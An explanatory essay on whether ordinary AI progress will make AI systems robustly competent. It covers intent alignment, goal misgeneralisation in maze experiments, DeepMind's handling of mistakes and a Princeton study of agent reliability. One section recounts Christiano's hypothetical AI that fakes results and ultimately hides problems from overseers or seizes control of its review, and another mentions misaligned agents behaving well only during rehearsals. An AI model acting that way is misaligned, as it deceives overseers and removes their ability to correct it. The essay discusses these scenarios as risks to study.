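# Will ordinary AI progress make AI systems robustly competent?

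## What is capability robustness, and how does it differ from good intentions?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some researchers divide this into two problems. An AI must try to do the right thing, and it must be competent enough to succeed, including in situations its training didn't cover. Developers have commercial and scientific reasons to build competent systems whether or not they care about safety, so a common argument is that ordinary progress will produce competence and safety researchers should focus on motives. The usual word for this competence, "robustness", covers several things, and judging the argument requires knowing which of them ordinary progress is supposed to produce.

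In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished motive from competence using the example of a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant believes the employer likes apples and buys some, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned by Christiano's definition, which requires only that an agent is trying to do what its operator wants. Philosophers would call this definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*. The assistant has to aim at "whatever the employer wants", but can be wrong about what that is.

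Researchers now usually call this property intent alignment. It covers an assistant's motives but not its knowledge or ability. The same assistant may misread an instruction, miss a bad side effect because it doesn't know enough about the world, or, in the case with the most at stake, build a dangerous AI while trying to build a safe one. Teaching the assistant more about the employer's tastes would improve the shopping but wouldn't make the assistant more aligned. Asking first doesn't remove the problem, because a well-meaning assistant can also misjudge whether to ask about the fruit, given how much depends on the answer, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. These are all competence failures, meaning harm or botched tasks that come from a lack of knowledge, skill or care in execution rather than from what the agent is trying to do.

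Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise. It is also hard to apply to the least capable systems, since it may make no sense to ask whether an assistant is aligned with an employer the assistant cannot recognise or communicate with.

### Hubinger's definitions

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, published a set of definitions that includes a separate term for competence. An agent is *impact aligned* if it does not take actions that we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic, whatever the cause. An agent is *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike its training. The behavioural objective is the goal the agent appears to be pursuing, which an observer could in principle infer from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. Because performance is measured against this goal, an agent can be capability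 robust even if the goal is harmful.

Hubinger's version of intent alignment is more technical than Christiano's. An agent has it if the *optimal policy* for its behavioural objective is impact aligned. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation, and the optimal one is, roughly, what the agent would do if it never made a mistake. The reason for using the optimal policy emerged in an exchange with a reader, who imagined a robot bent on beating its owner at chess. While the robot can only find good chess moves, its goal looks harmless, but a much more capable robot with the same goal might work out how to drug the owner's tea. Considering how the robot would act if it pursued its goal flawlessly reveals the problem before the robot is able to cause it.

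Hubinger infers that intent alignment and capability robustness together yield impact alignment. If pursuing the agent's goal flawlessly would involve nothing terrible, and the agent pursues that goal well in every situation, then it should do nothing terrible. This is nearly true by definition, but an agent can pursue a goal well without pursuing it flawlessly, and its one failure could be a catastrophe. Under Christiano's looser definition of intent alignment, an AI could also cause harm by competently doing what its operator wants, if the operator wants something harmful.

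The implication also holds in only one direction, since an agent can be impact aligned while lacking good intentions, capability robustness, or both. An agent that freezes whenever it meets something new has poor capability robustness but may never hurt anyone. An agent with a terrible goal is also harmless for now if it has no ability to advance that goal. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good motives or robust skill, because an agent with too little ability or opportunity to do harm would have the same record.

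### Skill and goal in a maze

Outside the conditions it was trained in, a system may break, or it may competently pursue a goal that its designers never intended. In 2018 Christiano called these benign and malign failures. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, built on this distinction and proposed two axes of robustness, something like "capabilities" and "alignment". People had tended to treat robustness as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions.

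*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a maze experiment based on an idea of Hubinger's. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to train an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese. Each maze was newly generated, so the mouse had to learn to navigate rather than memorise a route, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese at random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. It could still navigate mazes, but it had learned to pursue the corner instead of the cheese, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

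In the reverse case, a mouse has learned to seek cheese wherever it lies, and someone puts it in mazes ten times the size or gives it an upside-down picture of the maze. It still heads for the cheese whenever it can see a way, but it runs into dead ends and gets stuck. This is a failure of capability robustness, because the mouse still has the same goal but can no longer pursue it competently. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* gave a real example from robotics. Some robots plan their movements by searching for the path that scores best on a goal their engineers wrote down. On unfamiliar tasks they often do badly because the search cannot find a good path, even though the goal is unchanged.

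Neither mouse gets the cheese, so reward alone can't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The reward in the new setting must be low, and the agent's movements must be better explained by the pursuit of *some* goal than by a mechanism with no goal. A mouse that finds its way to an empty corner meets both conditions, while one that bumps against a wall meets only the first. More capability robustness is good only to the extent that the goal is good. Langosco and colleagues suspect that competent failure is the more dangerous kind, and Mikulik agrees, adding that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to continued competence in pursuit of the wrong objective.

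The real agent behaved less consistently than the mouse in the story. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five patch at the top right, and found that it had several goals that depended on context. In some unfamiliar mazes it went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. Someone also has to decide what the right goal was. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs in which the red line stood in its way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake if the designers cared about lines but not if they cared about yellow things, and the training had not distinguished between the two.

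### Distribution shift

In each of these cases, the situations in use differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this shift precisely for mazes and similar environments, and explains mathematically why good results in training can hide a bad failure.

Each possible layout is called a level, and training and deployment are two probability distributions over the same set of levels. In most training levels, going to the corner also gets the agent to the cheese. In a few, called distinguishing levels, an agent can be perfect at reaching the corner and still score more than some amount *C* below the best possible score for reaching the cheese. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, and scores run from 0 to 1.

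A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the ordinary levels. In the distinguishing ones it can lose at most the whole score of 1, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops when a policy is good enough, say within ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse counts as good enough. In deployment it can then lose more than *C* in a share β of levels, and so more than β*C* on average. For example, with the invented values α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average in training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

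Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a wrong goal, but the same arithmetic applies to a missing skill. If one training level in a hundred is a large maze, a mouse that can't solve large mazes loses at most 0.01 of its average score, and the trainer may not notice until large mazes become the norm.

The theorem shows only that such a policy *can* pass, not that training will produce it. In a platform game where the agent had to reach a coin, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. Varying the cheese's position was less effective in the mouse experiment, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region around the corner.

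### Which situations count?

A reader of Hubinger's post objected that "performs well in situations unlike its training" is an incomplete definition of capability robustness, because neither "well" nor the range of situations has a fixed meaning. The objection relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. An agent can do well in unseen cases only if they resemble the ones it has seen in some way that its method exploits. For any mouse, one can invent mazes in which everything it has learned is misleading, with walls that look like passages or cheese that looks like wall. If all such mazes count, no agent is capability robust. The reader guessed that Hubinger meant an agent that keeps learning in deployment, or one that notices when it can't handle a situation and fails gracefully.

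The same reader also raised the case of an AI researcher who means well and unwittingly builds a dangerous system. By Hubinger's implication, someone with good intentions who causes a catastrophe must lack capability robustness. But it is unclear in what sense this researcher lacks it, since he may be excellent at everything else he does. The answer depends on whether building a new kind of machine counts among the situations we judge him on, and whether someone can be said to perform well despite one disaster in an otherwise fine career.

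I think the objection is right, though it does less damage than it may seem to.

An agent's capabilities are robust only relative to a set of situations and a standard of success. Once someone names the set, definite results become possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable score. They prove that an agent within ε of the optimum in this contest is also within ε of the best attainable score under *every* distribution over the named levels. The proof assumes that training can reach the difficult levels and that the reward there is reliable. In their experiments, existing methods did not always find such an agent. The result also doesn't cover levels outside the set.

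Measurement raises a similar difficulty. Mikulik admitted that his two axes didn't obviously correspond to anything measurable. One commenter suggested inferring the goal behind a system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system on that goal, and counting the training steps it needs to match the original. Systems could then be compared, but someone would still have to choose the new setting.

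### Four senses of "robust"

We also need to choose a standard of success, and people who call a system robust may have any of four in mind. One is good average performance on new inputs. Two mice that each get the cheese in 99% of runs over a hundred unfamiliar mazes are equally robust by this standard.

Two mice run the same 100 mazes many times. Mouse A succeeds 99% of the time in every maze, and its failures are random. Mouse B always solves 99 of the mazes and always fails in the other one. If robustness means consistency between runs, B is more robust, and its owner can learn which maze to keep it out of. If robustness means resistance to an adversary, A is more robust, because an adversary who can choose the maze can make B fail every time, while A still succeeds 99% of the time.

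The remaining standard is the absence of very rare disasters. Suppose either mouse had a one-in-a-million chance per run of gnawing through a cable and burning down the building. If the fire counted only as one missed piece of cheese, the mouse's average score would barely change. Repeated runs would look the same as before, and the fire could happen without an enemy causing it.

AI systems can improve on one of these standards without improving on the others. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, raises the possibility that worst-case performance against an adversary will keep lagging behind average performance as systems improve. The effect of ordinary progress on robustness may therefore differ depending on whether we measure average performance, consistency, avoidance of rare disasters or resistance to adversaries.

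## Why would ordinary progress make AI systems robust?

Developers lose customers when their products fail, so they work to make them fail less often. Some safety researchers conclude that they can leave competence to the rest of the industry and spend their own time on what AI systems are trying to do. At full strength the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mistakes cost performance and money, so developers already work to remove them.
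2. Mistakes are visible and the world corrects them, while a wrong goal may leave performance intact.
3. No adversary stands behind a mistake, so testing, staged release and independent checks work against it.
4. An AI that means well helps people to find and fix its own errors.
5. Safety researchers are few, so they should work on motivation.

This version is a reconstruction from remarks that several people made in different years and for different purposes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating all of it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from the AI company Google DeepMind. They name greater capability as a remedy for mistakes and point out that many people are already working on it. Christiano (2020) may have made the link to progress earlier, in the talk *Current work in AI alignment*. An abstract of the talk attributes to him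 the view that competence might improve with time while alignment remains a separate challenge, but a language model wrote the abstract, so it is weak evidence of what he said.

### Christiano's and Shah's priorities

Christiano left an AI's errors, including moral and psychological ones, out of his definition of alignment. He thought a broader definition would also be defensible, but it would include many subproblems that he considered "much less urgent" and expected to need totally different techniques. He gave no argument there for the difference in urgency and did not mention capability progress.

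Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a reason in a reply that compared Christiano's split with an older one, in which researchers first define exactly the behaviour they want and then build a system that produces it. Under the older approach, a small error in the definition can be disastrous, because a system that optimises hard for a slightly wrong measure may end up far from what anyone wanted. Shah thought errors of competence would do damage more gradually. An AI that tries to do what people want could certainly make mistakes, he wrote, but seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for the exception Christiano had already named, a well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned successor. Shah hoped to solve the motivation problem and leave competence for later, because he thought solving motivation would solve most of the problem.

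Shah's claim is about how bad mistakes are, not whether they will go away. Someone could accept it and still expect AI systems to remain careless for decades.

Another participant in the discussion objected that the split moved problems he thought crucial and urgent into the "competence" half, which implied that they mattered less. His examples were helping people to understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that it was bad to use a definition to implicitly raise or lower the priority of research, and said he should not have written the sentence about urgency and techniques. He also did not think it obvious that alignment had a higher priority than these problems or other aspects of safety. He kept the distinction because people who disagree about the importance of two problems still need to be able to discuss them separately.

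Shah also said he would support the split without the implied ranking, though he suspected it was too late to separate the two. He would still defend the claim that motivation contains the most urgent part. Anyone who cites Christiano's definition to justify neglecting robustness is therefore relying on a sentence that Christiano withdrew.

### Incentives and visible mistakes

The premise about money is the most familiar of the four and has the fewest explicit defenders. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices, and the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier. The unpaid supplier complains to the company, which complains to the developer. The developer then has a record of the error and a commercial reason to fix it. None of them needs to care about AI safety for this to happen. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar premise when they refer to the many existing efforts to make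 AI systems more capable, but they do not explain the incentive.

Shah had expressed broader confidence in 2019 in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He very roughly guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if the people then concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it. AI Impacts also recorded that he had more faith than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up.

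The 90% estimate is awkward support for the argument because it is about AI systems with bad goals, which makes it a reason to worry less about motivation. If researchers fix every kind of problem as it appears, they have no special reason to focus their limited effort on one kind. The argument for focusing on motivation needs evidence that developers will notice mistakes but miss wrong goals.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI claimed in 2022 that capabilities generalise further than alignment, which would explain such a difference. They meant that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations in which its apparent good behaviour breaks down. A system with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and its plans fail. Training then changes the system until its predictions improve. Many domains share the same facts and methods of reasoning, so a system that has learned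 them in one domain can use them in another.

Nothing corrects goals in a comparable way. Two systems can hold identical beliefs about the world but have different goals, and training cannot distinguish between them while both goals lead to the same actions, as reaching the corner and reaching the cheese did for the mouse. Once the systems gain new powers or options, their goals may lead to different actions, while their skills work as well as before. Soares compared this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured genetic fitness and produced minds that can do many other things. People use those minds for their own purposes and often choose to have few children or none.

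However, Soares and Yudkowsky claim only that an AI's skills generalise further than its goals, and those skills could still fall short of what is needed to prevent a disaster. They also offered the claim as a reason to fear capable systems with bad goals, though others may infer from it that competence is less of a worry.

Events also correct only the beliefs that they test. An AI that manages a power grid may have a false belief about how its equipment behaves at minus 40 degrees, and the error will cause no harm until the temperature falls that low. Like a wrong goal, a missing skill can go unnoticed in training, as with the mouse that rarely encountered a large maze. The premise is most likely to hold for mistakes that are common and quickly noticed, such as the misdirected payment.

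In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano explained how a wrong goal could stay hidden for much longer. He imagined an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review, not about the employer's welfare. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work, since that is usually the best way to get a good review. Sometimes the employee fakes some numbers. The employer notices a week later and starts judging each week's work by how it looks after a month, and the faking stops.

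AI developers could repeat this for every failure they see. Each time, they would judge the system over a longer period, and this would fix the failure, but the system would still pursue only good reviews. Any remaining problems would involve longer delays or more elaborate schemes than any yet observed, so people would have no precedent to alarm them. In Christiano's bad outcome, AI systems eventually find a way to secure good reviews permanently, either by keeping people from ever discovering the problems or by taking control of the review.

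A wrong goal stays hidden in this way only if pursuing it includes satisfying whoever checks the system. The corner-seeking mouse's goal doesn't stay hidden, because the owner can see that the mouse hasn't got the cheese. The contrast between visible mistakes and hidden goals is therefore strongest for systems capable enough to know what their overseers want to see.

Christiano also told Filan that it may be hard to know which remedies are band-aids and which fix the underlying problem. Developers face the same difficulty with mistakes. If they respond to complaints by training the mouse on large mazes, they will fix its performance there but may learn nothing about upside-down ones. But the remaining mistakes turn up at arbitrary times, often when they do no harm, and developers can learn from those. Christiano's employee, by contrast, would wait until nobody could undo the damage.

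### DeepMind's treatment of mistakes

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to "severe harm", which they define as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They consider systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, none of which is individually at fault.

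They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, when the AI did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, and people lose power.

The definition depends on what counts as knowing, and the DeepMind researchers use the word very broadly. An AI "knows" a reason for its output if the reason is present in the system or in its training and the system could in principle predict it. Even if the AI can't put the reason into words, it knows the reason if researchers could train a small program to detect it in the model's internal activity. If an AI tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.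 A loan program that rejects minority applicants because part of the model responds to their minority status is misaligned, even though it may be odd to say that the program is trying to do anything.

As a result, mistakes in this paper are a narrower class than competence failures. If a model handles a task badly because of a quirk in its training, many people would call it incompetent, but the broad definition could count this as misalignment, which the researchers do want to study. Setting mistakes aside therefore doesn't mean they are setting aside everything that Christiano would count as a failure of knowledge or ability.

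The first reason for the decision is that mistakes involve no adversary. An agent that does not know about the worn transmission line will overload it in a realistic rehearsal just as it would in service, so a rehearsal can expose the error. A misaligned agent, however, may recognise the rehearsal and behave well until it is over. Shah and colleagues conclude that standard safety engineering, including testing, should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit that this partly reflects how high a bar "severe harm" is. Where there are adversaries, they expect the protections that defenders build against deliberate attack to stop accidents too.

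They therefore judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They nonetheless list four remedies:

- **Improve AI capabilities.** Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making systems more capable is "a major component" of reducing the risk.
- **Avoid extreme stakes.** There are few settings in which a small number of actions could cause severe harm without an adversary, and people can keep AI out of them. The leaders of the United States and China, for instance, have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
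- **Use shields.** A separate system checks that each action is safe before the AI carries it out. An AI that cooled data centres used this method, among others, to stay within safe operating limits.
- **Deploy in stages.** Developers test a system widely and move it to higher stakes as they find and fix problems, as makers of self-driving cars do.

After this list, the paper comes closest to stating the whole argument explicitly. It says that many efforts to make AI more capable already exist and that severe harm from mistakes seems much less likely than the other kinds, so mistakes are not a major focus and fall outside its scope.

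The comparison with human error is reasonable for something like a power grid, where engineers have long experience of accidents, but less convincing where that experience is missing. Human operators make different mistakes at different times, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at about the same time. Tests can also miss rare errors. Shah and colleagues themselves expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow significantly as AI systems act more on their own.

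They also describe mistakes that greater capability might not prevent. Doctors often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only the digital records may decide badly however well it reasons. A more capable AI might know that it should ask, but it can do so only if someone has given it a way to. Systems that break a large problem into nested parts have a similar weakness, since the part working on a subproblem may lack the constraints on the whole problem.

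The researchers name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which scientists have already warned about. Without such a warning, an AI might have created these organisms in good faith. The other setting is military use, where competition could push a country to deploy an AI despite the risks. The listed remedies are weakest in these two settings, because a developer cannot keep AI away from a danger that nobody has recognised, and a military under pressure may skip the staged deployment.

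### Help from a well-meaning AI

Christiano and Shah both expected a well-motivated AI to make up for some of its own ignorance. Christiano told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he used to think an AI would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He later came to think it would be enough for the AI to respect people's short-term preferences well enough, since people could then still correct course. Most people want to know what the system is doing and to be able to stop it, so an AI that respects these preferences gives its operators a chance to catch errors that it cannot catch itself.

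Shah thought it would probably be easy to get such an AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and, in the meantime, avoid irreversible, high-impact actions. He also suggested that slightly flawed motives might do little harm, because an AI that mostly wants to be corrected would help people correct the flaw.

If this is right, an AI could start with modest abilities, act cautiously and become more competent with human help. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people's values from manipulation, because that takes great competence and an attacker leaves no time to acquire it, though he thought this problem was further off. The participant who had objected to the ranking doubted that this approach would work even in the basic case, because an AI that barely understands human values may not know which of its actions are irreversible in the ways that matter.

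If an overseer asks an AI for the side effects of its plan, even an honest AI can report only the ones it knows about. Shah and colleagues consider an AI that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not foresee. Asking for the side effects would not reveal those properties. They recommend this kind of oversight against misalignment, but it does not catch mistakes the AI is unaware of.

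### Four strengths of conclusion

People who say that progress will take care of robustness may mean any of four things, each stronger than the last.

| Conclusion | Premises it draws on | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness arrives eventually | Developers' incentives and the visibility of mistakes | Further progress can remove the errors that remain |
| It arrives before the stakes become extreme | The same two, plus testing and staged release or help from a well-meaning AI | Competence at avoiding harm keeps pace with the power to cause it |
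| It arrives in time without dedicated research | Developers' incentives, in a much stronger form | Developers bear enough of the cost of rare disasters, and ordinary engineering can prevent them |
| Safety researchers should leave it alone | All four, especially the contrast between visible mistakes and hidden goals | An extra researcher does more good on motivation, and the two problems are separable |

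The easiest of these claims to believe is that AI systems will *eventually* become robust, at least in their average performance, which customers notice every day. It's harder to be confident about disasters so rare that no customer has seen one yet. Either way, the conclusion has little practical use unless we also know when robustness will arrive, or at least the order of events. For example, if an AI system causes a blackout, it doesn't help the grid operator that the system would have become reliable ten years later.

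A system can become competent at a task before it can do it safely. An AI might learn to design new organisms some time before it learns to recognise the dangerous ones. Higher average ability would not close this gap if each new ability brought a new danger.

Shah and colleagues hope to avoid surprises of this sort because they expect general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power and research effort increase. This "approximate continuity" would let developers test their safety methods at each level of capability before moving to the next. As evidence, they cite a study that extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Predictions that accurate are good enough to rule out a sudden jump from very low scores to very high ones, but not to distinguish a system that fails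 once in a thousand runs from one that fails once in a million.

Their assumption also fits misuse and misalignment better than mistakes. They can tolerate a moderately large jump in ability because the harms that most concern them require complex plans, which an AI can carry out only if it performs reliably. But an AI that gets only half the steps right is already dangerous when it operates a power grid, even though it would be a limited threat as a cyberattacker.

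Progress that is smooth relative to research effort can still be very fast in calendar time. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan suggested to Albanie, a co-author of the paper, that if AI systems take over AI research, research effort could itself rise very quickly, and capabilities with it. Albanie agreed that the paper's assumptions allow for this. Shah and colleagues accept that people might then have very little time to notice and react to problems, and they propose that AI systems take on more of the safety work. The case for robustness arriving in time would depend heavily on the AI's help, so the AI would have to be both well-meaning and good enough at safety research.

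The claim that robustness will arrive without dedicated research depends on who pays for failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI product handles a million tasks a year and that one in a hundred goes wrong at a cost of $50. A developer who has to compensate its customers would lose $500,000 a year, and should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent the failures. Suppose the product also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Regulation or compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but neither is part of ordinary capability progress.

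Shah and colleagues do not claim that AI systems will become robust without deliberate work. They expect safety engineering to contain mistakes only as long as people continue to apply it to AI systems. Their staged deployment also begins with systems that developers have built to "a high degree of robustness", using the methods the paper proposes against misalignment. These include automatically searching for inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. Someone has to develop those methods, so the plan for mistakes relies in part on robustness research.

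Whether safety researchers should work on robustness depends on their priorities as well as their forecasts. Even if ordinary progress will make AI systems robust, extra research might bring that about sooner and prevent some disasters in the meantime. Even a researcher who expects mistakes to persist could choose to work on motivation instead, because hostile AI systems seem more likely than mistaken ones to kill everyone, which was Shah's original reason.

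The advice also assumes that researchers can solve motivation first and add competence later. The participant who objected to Christiano's ranking doubted this too. If researchers could write down exactly what an AI should want, they could give the same goal to a series of ever more powerful optimisers. Motivation in Christiano's informal sense is harder to transfer. For example, one proposed way to obtain good motives is to train an AI to imitate a well-meaning human. But researchers would have to add something to the imitation to make it more capable, and the resulting system might not keep the human's motives. Shah agreed that, at least for now, nobody can specify motivation formally enough to solve competence without knowing how the motivation problem was solved. Some work on competence would then have to wait for that solution, and ordinary progress, which continues without it, may produce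 skills that don't fit it.

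## Are more capable models more reliable?

If competence can be left to the industry, AI systems should become more dependable as they become more capable. Researchers first tested a similar prediction on image classifiers, programs that label photographs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many classifiers on images like those in their training data and on images from other sources. The classifiers usually did worse on the new images, but their accuracy on familiar images closely predicted their accuracy on new ones. This pattern held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Developers who worked only on ordinary accuracy therefore usually improved performance under distribution shift too. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

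These results support the argument for average performance. But an image classifier normally has to choose a label, while a language model can also decline to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The older models often avoided the question. Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but were also much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have declined. People who checked the answers often missed the errors. The newer models also made mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking.

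Accuracy and the number of wrong answers can rise together. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, an older model gets 40 right, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong. Its successor answers all 100, getting 70 right and 30 wrong. The successor is far more capable, but it gives a trusting user three times as many wrong answers.

### How the Princeton study tested agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, so its mistakes can change a booking or delete a file. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much such agents had improved by testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

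The researchers took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want to know more than how often a system works. They measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes in conditions (robustness), whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how often and how badly it breaks rules (safety). They did not cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent has good goals.

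The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. Humans typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Another team had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

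Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrote every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A program made some of the agent's tool calls fail, as if a server had timed out. The third kind of change affected only formatting, such as writing "14:00" as "2:00 PM" or renaming a database field. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

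### Consistency

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund, and the agent would approve the request in only three runs out of five under the same policy. Whether the customer gets the money is partly luck. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are with a metric called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The agent scores 1 on a task it always solves or always fails, and 0 on a task it solves half the time.

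Two agents can both have 60% accuracy but get very different scores. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

In practice the second agent would score higher than it deserves, with an expected score of 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23. With only five runs, it would by luck solve some tasks every time and others only once or twice, so its results on those tasks would look more consistent than they are. An earlier version of the study made the opposite error. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent's runs did not all succeed or all fail, according to the study's public website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Four readers independently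 noticed the mistake, and the figures below use the corrected formula.

The tracker lists exact scores, with separate pages for the GAIA results and for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, in March 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the table, all scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

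| | GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
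| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rule compliance | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 solves nearly five times as many tasks as Claude 3 Haiku but is much less consistent. With five runs per task, a consistency score of 0.84 means two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 10% of the time, while a score of 0.60 means they differ about 25% of the time.

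The older model is consistent because it nearly always fails. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². The minimum is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy and 0.07 at 62.8%. This metric therefore depends on accuracy at both extremes, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. An agent that improves from very low accuracy loses the consistency that came from constant failure, and may regain it only once it succeeds most of the time. The GAIA scores loosely fit this pattern. The four most accurate agents solved between 68.5% and 79.2% of tasks and had consistency scores of 0.83 or 0.84, about the same as Claude 3 Haiku, while most agents with middling accuracy were less consistent.

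A flat trend in outcome consistency can hide a large practical improvement, because an agent that goes from reliable failure to reliable success keeps the same score. But the low consistency scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA are still a problem for users, because there are many tasks these models solve only some of the time.

The researchers also compared the steps that agents took across repeated runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in different orders. A coding agent might write its tests before the code in one run and after it in the next, which makes its work harder to audit. The amount of computation also varied a great deal between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

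### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred tasks, it should have solved about 80 of them. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group the tasks by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average of these gaps from 1.

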